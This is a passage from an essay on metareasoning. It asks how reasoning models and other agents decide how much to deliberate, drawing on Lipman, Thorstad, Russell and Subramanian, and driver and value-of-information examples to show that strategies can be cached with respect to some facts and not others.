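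Testing the number is now a third option. The agent may not know how long the test takes or whether a calculator can do it, and finding out is a fourth option that takes an unknown amount of effort. Let $D_0$ be the set of plain actions. $D_1$ adds ways of choosing among those actions, $D_2$ adds ways of choosing among the options in $D_1$, and so on. Lipman asks whether the sequence ever reaches a complete set, which already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

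Going through all the finite levels is not generally enough. Consider a procedure that first investigates an uncertainty from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and continues like this for as long as it runs. Every step belongs to some level, but the whole procedure belongs to none of them, so it is a new option that appears only after all the finite levels. Mathematicians have a way of counting past the whole numbers, using what they call transfinite ordinals. Lipman proves that if the construction continues far enough, it reaches a level $\alpha$ where

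$$D_{\alpha+1}=D_\alpha$$

and nothing new appears after that. The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions, for instance if the agent's computations can produce only a limited number of different outputs, run for a limited number of steps, and each bear on a limited number of uncertainties.

The regress therefore need not be endless, in the sense that a complete description of the agent's options exists. But the economist building the model works through the levels, while the agent just takes whichever option in the complete set looks best, relying on what Lipman calls a "gut-level" view of the options before any computation. The theorem assumes this view without explaining where it comes from. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

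Lipman's result therefore supports the regress argument's conclusion that deliberation, however elaborate, starts from a valuation the agent did not work out. Lipman adds that such an agent's choices may depend on how a problem is laid out. For example, someone with a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the second is always better than the first, but may well miss this if the better one is in row 20,000.

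Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that any real agent faces the problem these limits describe, because the effort of solving each further level rises quickly while the benefit soon shrinks. He also reports a less reassuring theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin, whose version of the regress settles only if the agent's procedure picks the same action whatever the facts are, which would make the procedure a habit in the strictest sense.

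Thorstad answers by judging each level separately. An agent faces one question about what to do, another about how to deliberate, and perhaps a third about how to choose a way of deliberating. Each can have a best answer without a solution to the whole series, and the best response to a question far up the series may be to ignore it. Verdicts can also differ between levels, so a reasoning model's check can be pointless on a particular problem even though checking was a sensible policy to adopt.

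### Choosing the program instead of the thought

In computer science, Russell and Subramanian (1995) make a similar but more practical argument in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They describe a chess program that always finds the right move eventually but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. A second program could help by deciding which positions the first should examine, but it also takes time, and its problem is often harder than the original.

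They propose to optimise the program instead of each decision. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal L_M$ the set of all programs that it can run, $E$ the environment, and $V$ a measure of how well a program does there. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l^*=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,E)$$

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by caching on purpose. The designer searches and the agent runs the result, which has the same form as Millidge's amortised optimisation.

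Russell and Eric Wefald had earlier written *Do the Right Thing* (1991), a book about agents that reason about their own reasoning. According to a summary by Furcy (1999), they recommend compiling both how an agent chooses actions and how it chooses what to think about, so that it makes the same decisions faster. On this view, a stored way of deciding when to think is a normal part of a well-designed agent.

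Reinforcement learning is a rough, automatic version of the designer's search. It can find a suitable amount of deliberation by trial and error, without anyone calculating it. This works only if the right amount stays about the same across problems or varies with something the model can detect.

He and Feng (2026), in *When to Think Deeply*, trained a separate controller for this decision. A fast model first answers a mathematics question without writing out any reasoning. The controller reads the question and the answer, along with signs of the fast model's confidence, and predicts how much a slower reasoning model would improve the answer ($\Delta Q$) and how much the extra reasoning would cost ($C$). The slow model takes over if

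$$\Delta Q-\lambda C\ge\tau$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost and $\tau$ is a threshold. On 5,000 test questions, the controller called the slow model 8.2% of the time, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 48.9%. Calling the slow model equally often on random questions lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

Of the controller's 410 calls, 111 (about 27%) turned a wrong answer into a right one. The net gain was only 51 answers, so about 60 calls must have turned a right answer into a wrong one, even though the controller had predicted that recomputing would help. The controller decides case by case whether to recompute an answer, but it always applies the same threshold, which He and Feng chose beforehand on other questions.

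### Three drivers

The commuter has memorised a route. The visitor has memorised a way of planning, which is to find the destination on the map, read the list of road closures and take the shortest open route. A third driver, a courier, plans as carefully as the visitor but never looks at the closures. Suppose all three have the list in the car and have heard about any other changes before they set out.

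| What has changed | Commuter | Visitor | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip starts from a friend's house | Has no route to follow | Arrives | Arrives |
| The office has moved | Drives to the old office | Arrives | Arrives |
| The bridge is closed | Drives to the barrier | Takes the tunnel | Drives to the barrier |
| The meeting is cancelled | Drives to the office | Drives to the office | Drives to the office |

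The courier recomputes by any ordinary standard, using the map to work out a new route each time, even to destinations the courier has never visited. An experimenter who varied only the starting point and the destination would find no sign of a habit. But when the bridge closes, the courier does exactly what the commuter does.

The bottom row shows a limit that all three share. A visitor can use the planning methods to work out how to reach the office, but not to judge whether the trip is still worth making. Judging that requires something in addition to this way of planning.

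Whether a reasoning strategy is cached or recomputed therefore depends on the facts in question, because it can recompute with respect to some facts and be fixed with respect to others. To test a strategy, an experimenter has to vary the facts one at a time, including those that stayed constant across the training problems.

Human shortcuts have the same structure. Thorstad describes someone who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This procedure works in any city and uses the facts about each hotel. But it doesn't distinguish a $149 room from a $1 room, and it rules out an excellent $100 room that is six miles away. If the person saw that room afterwards, they would probably wish they had booked it.

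### What moving up a level changes

One response to the courier example is that nothing has been gained, because a stored strategy fails to adjust when the facts change, just as a stored answer did. In some ways this is worse, since a bad way of planning spoils every journey that a closure affects, rather than the single journey spoiled by a bad memorised route. The courier's mistakes are also harder to see, because the careful work with the map looks like attention to the facts.

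But the problem does change, because the procedure covers far more situations than the stored answers did. Suppose a town has 40 places and 20 roads that are sometimes closed. There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible trips and about a million combinations of open and closed roads, so a driver who relied entirely on memorised routes would need an entry for each of about 1.6 billion cases. The visitor handles them all with a map, a list and one way of planning. Even the courier, who is wrong about closures, can make all 1,560 trips when every road is open.

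Training can produce this kind of gain in a neural network. In the key-and-hammer game, some models learned a switching rule that worked across all nine obstacles. The gain is limited to the facts the procedure takes in. Training also has to include enough cases where those facts matter, since a driver who has never met a closed road has no reason to learn to read the list.

A third view is that the thesis is true but trivial. Every finite reasoner starts from some procedure that it did not choose on the spot, so finding that reasoning models do too is hardly a discovery. Even the best mathematicians have characteristic ways of starting a problem. If all reasoning is cached in this sense, calling a model's reasoning cached does not identify a fault in it.

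The general claim is right, and it is a useful reply to anyone who expects written reasoning to free a model from caches altogether, because no finite reasoner could do without them. But we can't tell from the regress how high up the stored procedure is or which facts it ignores. The argument's conclusion is true of both the visitor and the courier, yet only one of them ends up at the barrier. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two a particular model is more like, and the answer can differ from one fact to another.

 

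A procedure can respond to every fact about the roads and still contain a fixed opinion about which steps are worth taking.

### Valuations stored in procedures

Suppose the visitor phones a traffic line before every trip. The bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open, or 60 if the visitor has to turn back at the barrier. The tunnel takes 30. If the bridge is closed on 10% of days, a driver who doesn't call should try the bridge, which takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes on average. A driver who calls uses the bridge when it is open and the tunnel when it is not, which takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 minutes on average. The information saves three minutes on average, so a one-minute call is worth making.

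In general, the value of learning a fact $f$ before choosing an action $a$ is

$$\mathbb E_f\Big[\max_a \mathbb E[r\mid a,f]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb E[r\mid a]$$

where $r$ is the reward. In the example this comes to $30p$ minutes if the bridge is closed on a proportion $p$ of days (for $p$ up to 25%). The call is worth a minute only if $p$ is above about 3.3%. If engineers repair the bridge and closures fall to 1% of days, the call saves 0.3 minutes and costs one. If the tunnel shuts for good and the visitor must try the bridge whatever the traffic line reports, the call saves nothing.

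A visitor who keeps calling has cached the instrumental value of information. The visitor still adjusts the route perfectly to each report, so the habit shows in the decision to gather the report rather than in the choice of route. A reasoning model's routine checks can have the same structure, as can an agent's practice of opening one more file or running one more search before it acts. Notes by Liu (1999) on Russell and Wefald's book list two cases in which computation is not worthwhile: when the time it takes outweighs the gain, and when it cannot make a difference. A procedure that always gathers more information does so even in these cases.

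A stored valuation can also make an agent think too little. Russell and Wefald considered a meta-greedy shortcut, in which an agent estimates the value of each single step of computation and performs the best one if it is worth the time it takes. Suppose a driver's usual route takes 40 minutes. An alternative takes 20 minutes if two junctions are both clear and 60 otherwise, and each junction is independently clear 40% of the time. If the driver learns only that one junction is clear, the alternative still takes 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 minutes on average, so the driver stays on the usual route. One check by itself therefore has no value, so a meta-greedy driver never makes it.

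Yet checking both junctions would save 20 minutes on 16% of days, or 3.2 minutes a day on average. If each check takes half a minute and the driver checks the second junction only if the first is clear, checking takes an average of 0.7 minutes a day. The driver uses the rule to compare the time spent checking with the time saved afresh every morning, and still always reaches the wrong answer.

These valuations are hard to question because they need not appear in the reasoning. A model may keep searching without ever writing that more information is always worth having. In Carroll's terms, the valuation is a rule the model applies rather than a premise it writes down. If the model did write the valuation down, it could examine it, but only by applying some other rule.

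### Noticing a bad strategy and changing it

*Metareasoning*, an introduction to the subject, divides reasoning about reasoning into monitoring, which is noticing how the reasoning is going, and control, which is changing it. A reasoner can do either without the other.

Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Yet people take longer over this kind of question than over versions without the trap, and they feel less sure of their answers. They seem to notice a risk of error and let the answer stand. Thorstad thinks this may be sensible control. A person who stopped to calculate every time they felt unsure would waste a lot of effort, so a good policy allows some wrong answers.

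Some bad strategies produce no twinge. The courier at the barrier can hardly miss that something has gone wrong, but the visitor who makes a useless call loses one minute and arrives on time, and nothing about the trip suggests that the call was unnecessary. Useless steps that do little harm are the hardest to notice from within. To find them, a reasoner has to keep a record, or occasionally skip the step and see whether anything changes.

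Revision may then use the same procedure that is under review. Suppose the visitor begins to wonder whether calling is worthwhile and, out of the habit of always gathering more information, keeps a log of the next 200 trips. The calls take 200 minutes in total and save only 60, because the visitor learns of just two closures, each of which would have wasted 30 minutes. The visitor therefore stops calling.

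The courier might also review the planning method by measuring all of last month's routes again on the same map. Each one turns out to be the shortest, so the courier concludes that the method works. The review fails because it leaves out the same fact that the planning did. A review can use the same procedure as the original reasoning and still find the error, but only if it includes the fact that the reasoning ignored.

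Someone else can supply that fact. When Chen and colleagues asked models why an answer had failed, the question hinted that there was an error to find. A model working alone has to get this signal from its own text or from the world, for example from a program that crashes. Its training determines how readily it responds to the signal.

People can also change the limits they work under. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can modify some of the bounds on thinking, so a reasoner optimises those bounds too. For example, a person can practise a skill until it takes less attention. A language model with fixed parameters cannot do this while it is in use, but it can adjust within a conversation, and a model with a memory file can save a note such as "don't recalculate figures that the user will delete". The note works only if the model reads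 it, recognises a case it covers and acts on it, and the model does all three using procedures stored during training.

A lasting change to those procedures usually comes from retraining, which adjusts the parameters without relying on the model's own judgement of its strategy. This avoids the courier's difficulty only if the new problems include closed roads and the reward depends on avoiding them. If the developers also overlook closures, retraining on a million more trips will make the courier faster at planning routes that are blocked.
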